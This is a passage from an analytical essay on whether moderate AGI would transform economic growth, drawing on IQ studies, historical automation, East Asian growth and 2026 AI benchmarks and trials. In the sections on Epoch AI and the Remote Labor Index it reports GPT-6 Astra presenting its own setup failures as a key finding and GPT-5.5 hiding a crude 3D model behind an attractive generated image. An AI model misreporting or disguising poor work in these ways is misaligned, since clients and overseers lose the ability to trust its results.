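*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) reports a similar pattern across the sciences. Only about 1,000 people a year win medals in the science olympiads, but medallists go on to win 10 percent of the most prestigious science prizes.

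Olympiad scores reflect years of practice and a strong interest in mathematics as well as intelligence, so they are not equivalent to IQ scores. Agarwal and Gaule deliberately leave open how much of what the scores measure is innate. Opportunity also matters, since contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34 percent fewer papers than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Even among Olympiad contestants, only 0.2 percent won a Fields Medal.

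### Why rare achievements depend more on high ability

Discovery appears to depend more on the most able people than ordinary work does, partly because a modest difference in average performance can produce a large difference in the chance of an exceptional result.

Suppose that scientific achievement correlates with IQ at only 0.31, as performance does in ordinary jobs, and that both follow a bell curve. The chance of exceptional achievement, defined as a level that only 1 person in 1,000 reaches, is then about 1 in 1,700 at IQ 100, 1 in 410 at IQ 120 and 1 in 66 at IQ 150. A person at 150 is six times as likely to reach that level as a person at 120, although their average achievement differs by only 0.6 standard deviations. People with an IQ above 150 are so rare that they would still make up fewer than 1 percent of the exceptional achievers. About 60 percent would have an IQ below 120.

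The real relationship in mathematics must be much stronger than the calculated one, because gold medallists had fifty times the chance of people with doctorates from the best departments, who are themselves far above average. Many other fields may be closer to the calculation.

More copies of an AI could make up for lower ability. Six copies at IQ 120 might achieve as many exceptional results as one at IQ 150, if their chances of success were independent. But among people, most of the variation in achievement that IQ does not explain comes from persistence, interests, opportunity and luck. Copies of one model would share their persistence, interests and mistakes. If the model tended to give up too early or choose dull questions, a million copies would achieve much less than a million different people at the same IQ.

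The evidence about people may no longer matter much for AI in mathematics. The economist Noah Smith notes on his blog Noahpinion that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The olympiad results are more relevant to fields where a moderate AGI would have only moderate ability.

### Soldiers

Armies can give many soldiers the same task and count the results, which allows a cleaner comparison than pay does. The American armed forces sort recruits into categories by their scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test. Category IIIA runs from the 50th to the 64th percentile, or an IQ of about 100 to 105. Category IIIB covers IQs of about 93 to 100, and Category IV about 81 to 92.

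*Are Smart Tankers Better?* (Scribner and colleagues, 1986) compared the test scores of American tank crews with their results on a firing range in Germany. Replacing a Category IV gunner with one from Category IIIA improved the results by about a third.

The research organisation RAND published two studies in 1992. In one, three-person teams had to get a communications system working. Lowering a team's average score from the middle of Category IIIA to the middle of Category IIIB, about six IQ points, reduced its chance of success from about two thirds to just under half. In the other, operators of the Patriot air defence system fought simulated air battles. A score one category higher improved their performance at least as much as another year of experience.

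Under Project 100,000, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara started in 1966, the US armed forces accepted more than 300,000 men they would previously have rejected, mostly for aptitude scores between the 10th and 30th percentiles. About 95 percent completed basic training, compared with about 98 percent of other recruits. But many needed extra instruction, and Hamilton Gregory's *McNamara's Folly* (2015) puts their death rate in Vietnam at about three times that of other American soldiers. Low ability was probably not the only cause, since the services gave an unusually large share of these men combat jobs.

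This evidence shows that a few IQ points can matter a great deal when soldiers operate complicated equipment, but it all concerns people of average or below-average ability, and a moderate AGI would be well above that range. The test's highest category starts at an IQ of about 122, so the test can hardly distinguish between people within the band of 120 to 150. A gunner or radio operator who already does nearly everything right has little room to improve. Planning a campaign or designing a weapon leaves more room, but none of these studies measured such work. They also measured how well soldiers did a task, which is only one part of what decides a war.

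### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

Some people think the benefits of extra intelligence run out not far above the human level. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Smith quotes his comparison with making a ball rounder, where further polishing makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Chollet accepts that even smart people are not quite at the optimum, and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and unlimited memory. But he argues that people can get most of those advantages from ordinary tools.

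The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI can far outperform people at chess because human limits matter a lot there, but that few real tasks are like that. They also argue that many outcomes involve a lot of chance that no forecaster can remove. They predicted that AI would not be able to meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

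AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had previously won the forecasting contest, which is open to people and machines. In a separate Metaculus contest, a team of ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that it was 20 points.

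The Cup counts against the prediction, at least for people who forecast alone. The team contest fits either view, because two near-ties in a row could mean that both teams were close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, or that AI had just drawn level and was about to pull ahead. The next few contests should help show which is right. Metaculus also asks about many things besides geopolitics, so neither contest directly tests the prediction about elections.

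Smith adds that more data might not help, because in a chaotic system a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a huge error in predicting even the near future. Better forecasts can then take more resources than anyone has. He also suggests that people may already be close to the best possible performance at some everyday kinds of judgement. He writes that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when talking about mathematics but only fairly smart when recommending a restaurant.

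Returns to ability may also increase as ability rises. Second Thoughts argues that a less able programmer may make a plan with twice as many steps and take twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. In a large project with many levels of planning, the differences multiply further. The essay predicts the greatest effect in work that is complex, difficult and new, which fits the evidence on invention and mathematics. But it also states that extra intelligence might bring diminishing returns on very complex problems.

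The human studies don't support a ceiling on the benefits of intelligence within the human range. Earnings keep rising with ability in Finland and Norway, and scientific output keeps rising with ability among gifted children and olympiad contestants. These studies don't rule out a higher ceiling, because there are no people above the human range to study. If Chollet is right that the ceiling is close, a moderate AGI would already have most of the benefit that intelligence can bring, and superintelligence would add little. The case for large effects would then depend on the other four quantities.

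### Copying and data handling

Smith thinks those other quantities could be enough. He gives three reasons why AI might greatly raise productivity even if machines never become much more intelligent than people.

The first is copying, the idea behind the growth models that add workers. Smith compares adding minds by building data centres to finding a way to make more land in any city.

His second reason concerns unwritten know-how. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines that are so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says nobody knows exactly how Zeiss does it, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees. Chinese companies have a similar advantage in refining rare earths, built up over four decades. Smith imagines that competitors could use smart glasses, gloves and sensors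 to record everything their workers do. AI would then search the recordings for possible improvements, which the company would test one by one. This would take patience with data more than brilliance, and an AI at IQ 120 might do it well. But each trial would still take as long as the physical process, and Smith gives no example of a company that has caught up this way.

The third reason is more speculative. Smith suggests that some phenomena follow patterns regular enough to exploit but too complicated for any person to grasp or explain. Human language, his only clear example so far, seems to be one, since AI models learned to use it well although linguists never found simple laws for it. Plasma, air turbulence and parts of economics might be others. People can't divide up such a problem, because each would have to understand part of the pattern and explain it to the rest, while an AI could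 hold all the data in memory at once. If Smith is right, a moderate AGI could make some discoveries that no group of people could, even if it were no better than a bright person at any kind of reasoning that an IQ test measures.

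## Earlier waves of automation and of new workers

Economies have absorbed machines with no intelligence and hundreds of millions of new workers with ordinary intelligence. Firms would have to fit moderate AGI into their work, as they did with steam engines and electric motors, but it could also take on almost any desk job, as a new hire can.

### What steam, electricity and computers added to growth

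The economic historian Nicholas Crafts measured the contribution of each technology with an extension of the growth formula given earlier:

Contribution to growth = (equipment's share of national income × growth in the stock of equipment) + (its makers' share of output × their TFP growth) + spillovers

The steam figures below come from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), which leaves out spillovers, the gains that users get without paying the technology's makers for them, such as a better factory layout. The other figures come from *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001).

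| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steam in Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam in Britain | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| Steam in Britain | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| Steam in Britain | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| Steam in Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity in the United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity in the United States | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Computers and communications in the United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
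| Computers and communications in the United States | 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
| Computers and communications in the United States | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

A large economic effect, as defined here, requires about 2 extra percentage points of growth a year. Only computers in the late 1990s came close, and the estimate for them overstates their effect because it counts all investment in computers, including money that firms would otherwise have spent on other machines.

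The contributions are small mainly because the equipment earned a small share of income. Between 1850 and 1870, steam power per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year, but stationary engines earned only 1.2 percent of national income, so they added only 0.06 percentage points to annual growth. Railways accounted for most of steam's contribution in those years. The stock of computer hardware grew by almost 29 percent a year between 1974 and 1990, but it earned only 1 percent of income, so it added about 0.3 percentage points.

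AI computing capacity has recently grown much faster than that, by a factor of 2.6 in a year. Equipment that grew at this rate and earned 1 percent of national income would add nearly a percentage point to annual growth. No stock of equipment can grow this fast for long, but the calculation shows that a small income share would limit AI's effect on growth less than it limited steam's.

Small yearly contributions also add up. By Crafts's figures, steam raised British output per worker by about 22 percent over the 80 years from 1830 to 1910, a big change in living standards.

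British economic growth more than doubled in the industrial revolution, from 0.6 percent a year in 1760–1780 to 1.7 percent in 1780–1831. Steam contributed almost nothing to the increase. Additional labour and capital accounted for 1.4 of the 1.7 percentage points. So growth can double without intelligent machines, at least from a very low starting rate.

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for more than a century, through electrification, the rise of the chemical industry and the spread of computers. In *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate with Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy offers an explanation for this steady growth, using a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. If machines take over 1 percent of research tasks each year, the people who did those tasks can move to the others, so each remaining task gets about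 1 percent more people. If discoveries also become 1 percent harder to make each year, the two changes cancel and growth stays constant. Growth speeds up only if automation speeds up or machines take over every task. On this account, a century of steady growth is weak evidence about the effects of a moderate AGI, because such an AGI might take over a large share of tasks within a few years.

### Why the gains came late

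James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and steam's contribution to growth peaked some 80 to 100 years later. For most of that time the engine was not good enough. It used so much coal that water power remained cheaper for many users, and in 1830 British water wheels still supplied as much power as steam engines. High-pressure engines, which burned far less coal, became worthwhile for textile mills only after better boilers appeared in the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and farms had hardly any.

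Electricity had its largest effect on growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. In 1900 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to figures from the economist Paul David quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Factories ran their machines from shafts and belts. When owners bought electric motors, they at first used them to turn sections of the shafting and left the rest of the factory much as it was.

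The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then put up light single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one department without stopping the others. But David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that replacing old factories that still worked was not profitable. Most of the change came in the 1920s, when investment conditions were good and firms built new plants. TFP in manufacturing then grew by more than 5 percent a year for a decade, after three decades of less than 1 percent. Crafts estimates that spillovers supplied about 0.7 of the 0.98 percentage points that electricity contributed to growth in those years.

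Electricity was only one cause of the productivity growth of the 1920s. The end of mass immigration from Europe had made industrial labour 50 to 70 percent more expensive, relative to other prices, than a decade before. David and Wright think that firms therefore hired more carefully and kept workers longer, and that this reinforced the effect of the new factories.

The best-known complaint about the slow effects of computers came from the economist Robert Solow, who remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts finds it more puzzling that economists expected more so soon. Even before 1990, computers and communications equipment added more to yearly growth than steam ever did. Part of the difference arises because American statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality, and nobody has done so for steam engines. Crafts estimates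 that this accounts for a little under 0.2 percentage points, too little to change the result.

### Tractors and horses

Farm machines replaced animals as well as people. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Over roughly the same period, the number of farm workers fell from 11.7 million to 6 million. Richard Steckel and William White estimated in *Engines of Growth* (2012) that mechanised farming had raised American GDP by more than 8 percent by 1954, an average of less than 0.2 percentage points a year since 1910.

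*Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, by Manuelli and Seshadri, argues that farmers were right to wait before buying tractors, though many economists have thought them too slow. The price of a tractor of given quality fell steeply until the mid-1920s and then hardly changed, yet most farmers bought theirs after 1940. Tractors kept getting better, and although working with horses took a lot of labour, labour was cheap. Real farm wages fell by half between 1930 and 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950. A model in which farmers choose the most profitable equipment each year, without ignorance, habit or shortage of credit, reproduces the spread of the tractor well.

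If moderate AGI pushes down the wages of the people it competes with, employers have less reason to replace those who still have jobs. Employers also have less reason to wait for a better model of AI than buyers had with tractors, because they can rent AI by the hour and switch when a better one comes out. The owner of the data centre takes the risk that its chips will lose value.

### The telephone operators

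Telephone companies once employed operators, almost all young women, to connect each call by plugging a wire into a board. Mechanical switches could do this from 1889. The American telephone company AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and closed its last manual exchange in 1978. It was rich and well managed, knew the technology and made its own equipment, so the usual explanations for slow adoption don't apply.

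Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute AT&T's delay in automating telephone switching to how closely switching was tied to almost everything else the company did. AT&T had built its equipment, prices, billing and customer service around the operators, and had to change much of this before machines could replace them. The machines also paid off mainly in large cities. An exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible connections, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million, so manual switching became unmanageable as cities grew but remained practical in small towns.

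Once a city was ready, the switch to automatic telephone exchanges took a few minutes. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses AT&T's records, newspaper reports and census data to follow the effects in nearly 3,000 cities. The number of young women working as operators fell at once by 50 to 80 percent. Ten years later, women who had been operators before the change were less likely to have a job than operators in other cities, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. The effect was largest for women over 25, who were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working.

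Young women who entered the labour market afterwards were no less likely to have jobs. More of them became typists, secretaries or waitresses, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages in these cities fell. Many of the new secretaries worked in industries that had not employed secretaries before.

Here the machines described so far stop being a good guide to moderate AGI. A switching machine could only connect calls, so a woman who would have been an operator could become a typist instead. Moderate AGI could do the typist's job too, along with most new office jobs that firms might invent. People could still move into physical work, or into jobs where customers want a person, but they would have fewer options. Output could also rise more than it did after earlier automation, because firms would not have to wait for displaced people to fill the new office jobs.

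### East Asia and China

The fast-growing economies of East Asia are a better comparison in this respect, because they grew by adding workers who could do almost any ordinary job. They also grew far faster than any country did from steam or electricity. Alwyn Young's *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995) divides their growth into its sources, and Barry Bosworth and Susan Collins's *Accounting for Growth* (2008) does the same for China. The contribution of labour and capital in the table includes better education.

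| Economy | Period | Yearly growth (percent) | From more labour and capital (points) | From TFP (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 1966–1990 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| South Korea, without farming | 1966–1990 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| Hong Kong | 1966–1991 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| China | 1978–2004 | about 9 | about 5 | about 4 |

Singapore is the extreme case. The employed share of its population rose from 27 to 51 percent, and investment rose from about 10 to about 40 percent of output. Young found almost no growth in TFP. Chang-Tai Hsieh (2002) disputed this after measuring wages and returns to capital instead of quantities, and put Singapore's TFP growth more than 2 percentage points higher. Even if Hsieh is right, added labour and capital account for most of Singapore's output growth.

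Ordinary workers, with heavy investment in machines for them to use, were enough to keep growth at 7 to 10 percent a year for a generation. Nobody explains the growth of these decades by the arrival of unusually able people. That growth rate is well above the threshold for a large economic effect, but well below the explosive range of 20 to 30 percent, which no economy of any size has sustained for decades.

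Besiroglu cites East Asia's growth as a reason not to dismiss very fast growth from AI. Clancy accepts that such growth has happened but replies that a sudden influx of intelligence did not cause it. This objection counts against forecasts based on superintelligence more than against the case for moderate AGI, which depends on adding workers of a familiar kind.

A more serious difficulty is that these countries were catching up. They could buy machines and copy methods that richer countries had already developed, and sell those countries the products. A rich country that adopts moderate AGI would have no economy ahead of it to copy. It could still bring its weaker firms closer to its best ones, but beyond that it would need new ideas, and TFP would have to supply much more of the growth than it did in Singapore.

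The new workers could also do physical work. Many left farms for textile mills, shipyards and electronics factories, where a moderate AGI without robots could have done the design and accounting but none of the sewing or welding. The closest historical parallel to such a system would be a country that added tens of millions of office workers and no other workers, which no country has done.

Two other differences make moderate AGI look more powerful. First, workers in Singapore spent part of their earnings on food, housing and their children, while an AI needs only electricity and hardware, so its owner could reinvest more of what it produces. The owner would still need customers, though, and people who had lost their wages would buy less. Second, Singapore could not repeat its increase in employment, because the share of people employed had already risen from 27 to 51 percent and could not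 double again. Owners of moderate AGI could keep adding copies as long as chips and power were available.

China's entry into world trade is another test, since it gave rich countries access to the work of people living elsewhere, much as AI would give firms access to workers in a data centre. In *The Great Doubling* (2006), the economist Richard Freeman calculated that the opening of China, India and the former Soviet bloc had raised the number of workers in the global economy from about 1.5 billion to 2.9 billion by 2000. World growth rose only a little, and growth in the United States did not double, although a simple growth model might predict a huge jump in world output from so many new workers.

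The calculation counts less against the growth models than it seems to, because most of those people were already working before their countries opened up. Trade connected them to foreign customers but didn't add their whole output to the world's total. They also brought little capital with them, and their products had to be shipped overseas. Copies of an AI would be new workers, and a firm could give them work over the internet. Still, the episode suggests that forecasts based on the number of workers should also consider what those workers have to work with.

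### How quickly AI would spread

Whether moderate AGI has a large effect could depend on how quickly firms adopt it. In the earlier example without robots, free cognitive work raised output by 48 percent when σ was 0.3. If adoption took 30 years, that gain would add about 1.3 percentage points to yearly growth. Over 15 years it would add about 2.7 points, and over 5 years about 8. To double growth from 2 to 4 percent, the whole gain would have to arrive within about 20 years.

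The historical evidence seems closely balanced on whether AGI of moderate ability would be enough for large effects. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention. That average includes many poor countries, and the lags have become shorter for newer technologies. Once adoption starts, a technology usually takes 15 to 30 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final use, according to a survey of 265 innovations that Manuelli and Seshadri cite. Steam locomotives took 54 years, and hybrid corn took 4 to 12, depending on the place.

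Hybrid corn spread fast because a farmer could plant it in the same field with the same tools. Vaccines and antibiotics also spread quickly, and Feigenbaum and Gross point out that they required no significant change in medical practice. The technologies that spread slowly required people to reorganise their work. According to the IMF (2025), steam moved workers into factories, electricity meant new production lines, and computers changed how firms were administered. The disagreement about AI is therefore largely about whether people can fit it into their existing work, as farmers did with hybrid corn, or must reorganise their work to use it, as factories did with the electric motor.

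Americans took up generative AI quickly but used it for only a small share of their work. In a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, 55 percent of American adults under 65 were using it by August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. At a similar stage, about 20 percent had used personal computers and 30 percent the internet. But people used AI during only about 6 percent of their working hours, and in the Census Bureau's business survey that summer, just under one firm in ten used AI to produce goods or services. These figures are more than a year old and have surely risen, but they show how long it can take to go from trying a tool to depending on it.

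The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations and institutions can change only so fast, however quickly AI improves. *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, an article from the American think tank AEI, uses the telephone operators to make a similar argument about firms.

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, also expects slow and uneven change from AI as a general purpose technology, but says it could be revolutionary if it replaces human labour. Besiroglu says replacement might be faster because past inventions each automated a small part of production and required expensive changes to everything around it, while an AI that can do whatever a person can do could take over many tasks at once. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that AIs equal to human workers would spread extremely quickly because they would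 be easier to bring on than new employees. They could read all of a company's documents within minutes, and a firm that had found one good AI worker could copy it. He took the slow adoption of AI at the time as a sign that the models lacked important abilities.

This argument is strong for moderate AGI but much weaker for today's systems. The telephone operator's job was hard to automate because the machine could do only the central part of it, and AT&T had to rearrange everything else. A moderate AGI could answer the same emails, use the same software and ask the same colleagues for help as the person it replaced, and the customer would need little new equipment. Its breadth and autonomy would speed up adoption as well as increase what AI can do once firms adopt it.

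A moderate AGI could also help with some of the work of installing itself. AT&T needed two or three years to prepare an exchange for dial service. It had to obtain approval from regulators, build the switching equipment, give every subscriber a new telephone, and draw up new numbers and directories. A moderate AGI could have prepared the numbers and directories very quickly and helped to design the equipment, but regulators would still have had to approve the change, and workers would still have had to take the telephones to people's homes.

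Adoption would therefore probably be fastest in software, accounting and other desk work, where a firm can hand over a whole job and easily check the results. Ten years is a plausible guess for most of that work, or less if competitors were already saving a lot of money. Hospitals, factories and building sites would take longer. A superintelligence might find better ways to reorganise them, but it would wait just as long for permits, and owners would still have to decide whether to tear down working factories.

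## Tests of AI at work and signs in the economy

Nobody can measure the effects of moderate AGI before it exists, but the AI systems of 2026 already score above 120 on IQ tests. Researchers have tested them on real office tasks and freelance projects, and economists have looked for their effects on output, profits and employment. The systems still fail at most jobs they have to do from start to finish, and their effect on the economy as a whole is small.

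### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested whether AI could take over work from its own staff. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task has a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A model's score is the percentage it meets, and 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

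*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models a month later. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index did not reflect the 17-point gap between them.

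The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that takes judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow. In the November test, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, struggled to pick out the main findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. A research assistant of fairly ordinary ability would avoid several of these mistakes.

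Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65 percent doesn't mean AI is 65 percent of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. Someone would also have to find and fix each mistake. But automation can follow quickly once AI reaches the standard. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

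### Freelance projects and simulated workdays

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. It consists of 240 real projects from the freelance platform Upwork, including architecture, 3D modelling, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI result with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The best rate was 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

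Some of this rise came from a better set-up. The testers gave the models more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that American export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would still have been 14.6 percent, far above any other model's.

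The projects were worth just over $144,000 in total, about $600 each, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each one. If it had always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, not including the cost of paying someone to sort the good results from the bad. At that success rate, a professional may well be cheaper, though a client could still save money by using AI only for the kinds of projects it does well.

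AI can't yet reliably sort acceptable work from unacceptable work either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about earlier models. The automated judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had covered up a crude 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture from an image generator, and a judge could discover this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file.

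AI models score far higher on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, than on the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in about 71 percent of GDPval comparisons. The same model's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5 percent. GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and most call for a document, a spreadsheet or slides. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are longer and often require specialist software. Progress on GDPval has continued. In a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 scored 130 points more than Fable 5, according to Latent Space. If the scale works like chess ratings, judges would prefer the newer model's work about two times in three, but that doesn't show how often an employer would accept the work.

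ORGWorld tests whether a model can get through a simulated nine-hour workday, with changing duties and company rules to follow. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20 percent. A firm that used a model outside the best few would therefore underestimate what AI can do. Kan and colleagues built another test, GDPx, from 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design and finance, and deliberately left out government and real estate. A high score on such a test would be weak evidence about the economy as a whole.

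### Longer tasks and harder judgements

AI looks more impressive when measured by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts. METR extended its set of tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working month in under eight months and a working year in about 20 months.

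That result doesn't carry over to freelance work. Half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index took a professional less than 11.5 hours. Even a model with a 20-hour horizon should complete more than half of those, or over a quarter of all projects, but Fable 5 completed only about 16 percent. The Center for AI Safety also found that success did not fall as projects got longer. Models can finish some work, such as digital art, in minutes when it takes people hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

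METR found a similar limit with its newer tasks. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models are improving, since METR rated the best recent designs as borderline and those from a year earlier as clearly too weak. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI found that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's easier-to-check tasks.

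One likely cause is that companies train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and a program rewards the successful ones. This works well when a computer can test the answer, as in mathematics and code, but much less well when it takes months to learn whether a choice was good. Claude Mythos 5.2 fits this pattern. METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

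### Randomised trials

Most workers use AI as a helper, and the clearest way to measure how much it helps is to assign tools to people at random. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports the newest such trial, a pilot. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast.

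That is a large gain between two models from the same year. But the task was a single piece of programming with an easily measured result, which is the kind of work AI does best. Everyone had an AI model, so the trial doesn't show how much faster people are with AI than without it.

Earlier trials did compare work with and without AI. In a METR trial from the first half of 2025, 16 experienced software developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. In a later METR experiment, developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, though the data were also compatible with no effect. METR suspected that the true gain was larger, because many developers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI. The AI tools in these trials are now old, but the first trial is still a reason to distrust people's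 own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

### AI companies

If AI of present ability speeds up any industry, it should be AI research, because the researchers know the tools, can adopt a new model the day it is ready, and do nearly all their work on computers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at an AI company. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on models, computing power and staff.

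METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on METR's main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace by roughly 70 percent.

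*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Benchmark scores don't measure output, so a company whose scores rise twice as fast has not necessarily doubled the value of its products.

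Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code by then, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its capability index had risen at a steady rate, although one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

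The situation may have changed within weeks, or a company's leaders may speak more freely in an interview than its researchers do in a report. The public scores don't settle it. Mantell and Stewart write that Argon tied with Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index in October, and that Gemini was closer to the best models than at any time since February. If Anthropic had doubled its pace while Google kept its old one, Google should have fallen behind. Extra computing power may explain why it didn't, but the comparison makes a figure nearer 1.4 for Anthropic seem plausible.

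More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, considers what happens if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half deciding what to build and studying results. If each piece of code still needs as much of that other work as before, even instant coding can only double the amount of useful code. Google's combination of AI-written code and steady progress is what we would expect if such bottlenecks were strong.

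### Output and profits

Building data centres has had a larger visible effect on the economy than the work AI does in them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that this building has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent so far. Most of the money goes on imports, which add to other countries' output. Including the stock market boom that accompanied the building raises his estimate to about 0.6 percent. A large economic effect, as defined here, would add about 2 percent every year. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

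Sales of AI are growing much faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in the first months of 2026. But this growth started from a very small base. Li and Bye's figure of about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, after fivefold growth, implies about $200 billion a year at the end of 2026. That is less than 1 percent of American GDP, and part of it comes from customers abroad. Even if AI were worth three times what customers paid for it, their net gain would be only a little over 1 percent of GDP.

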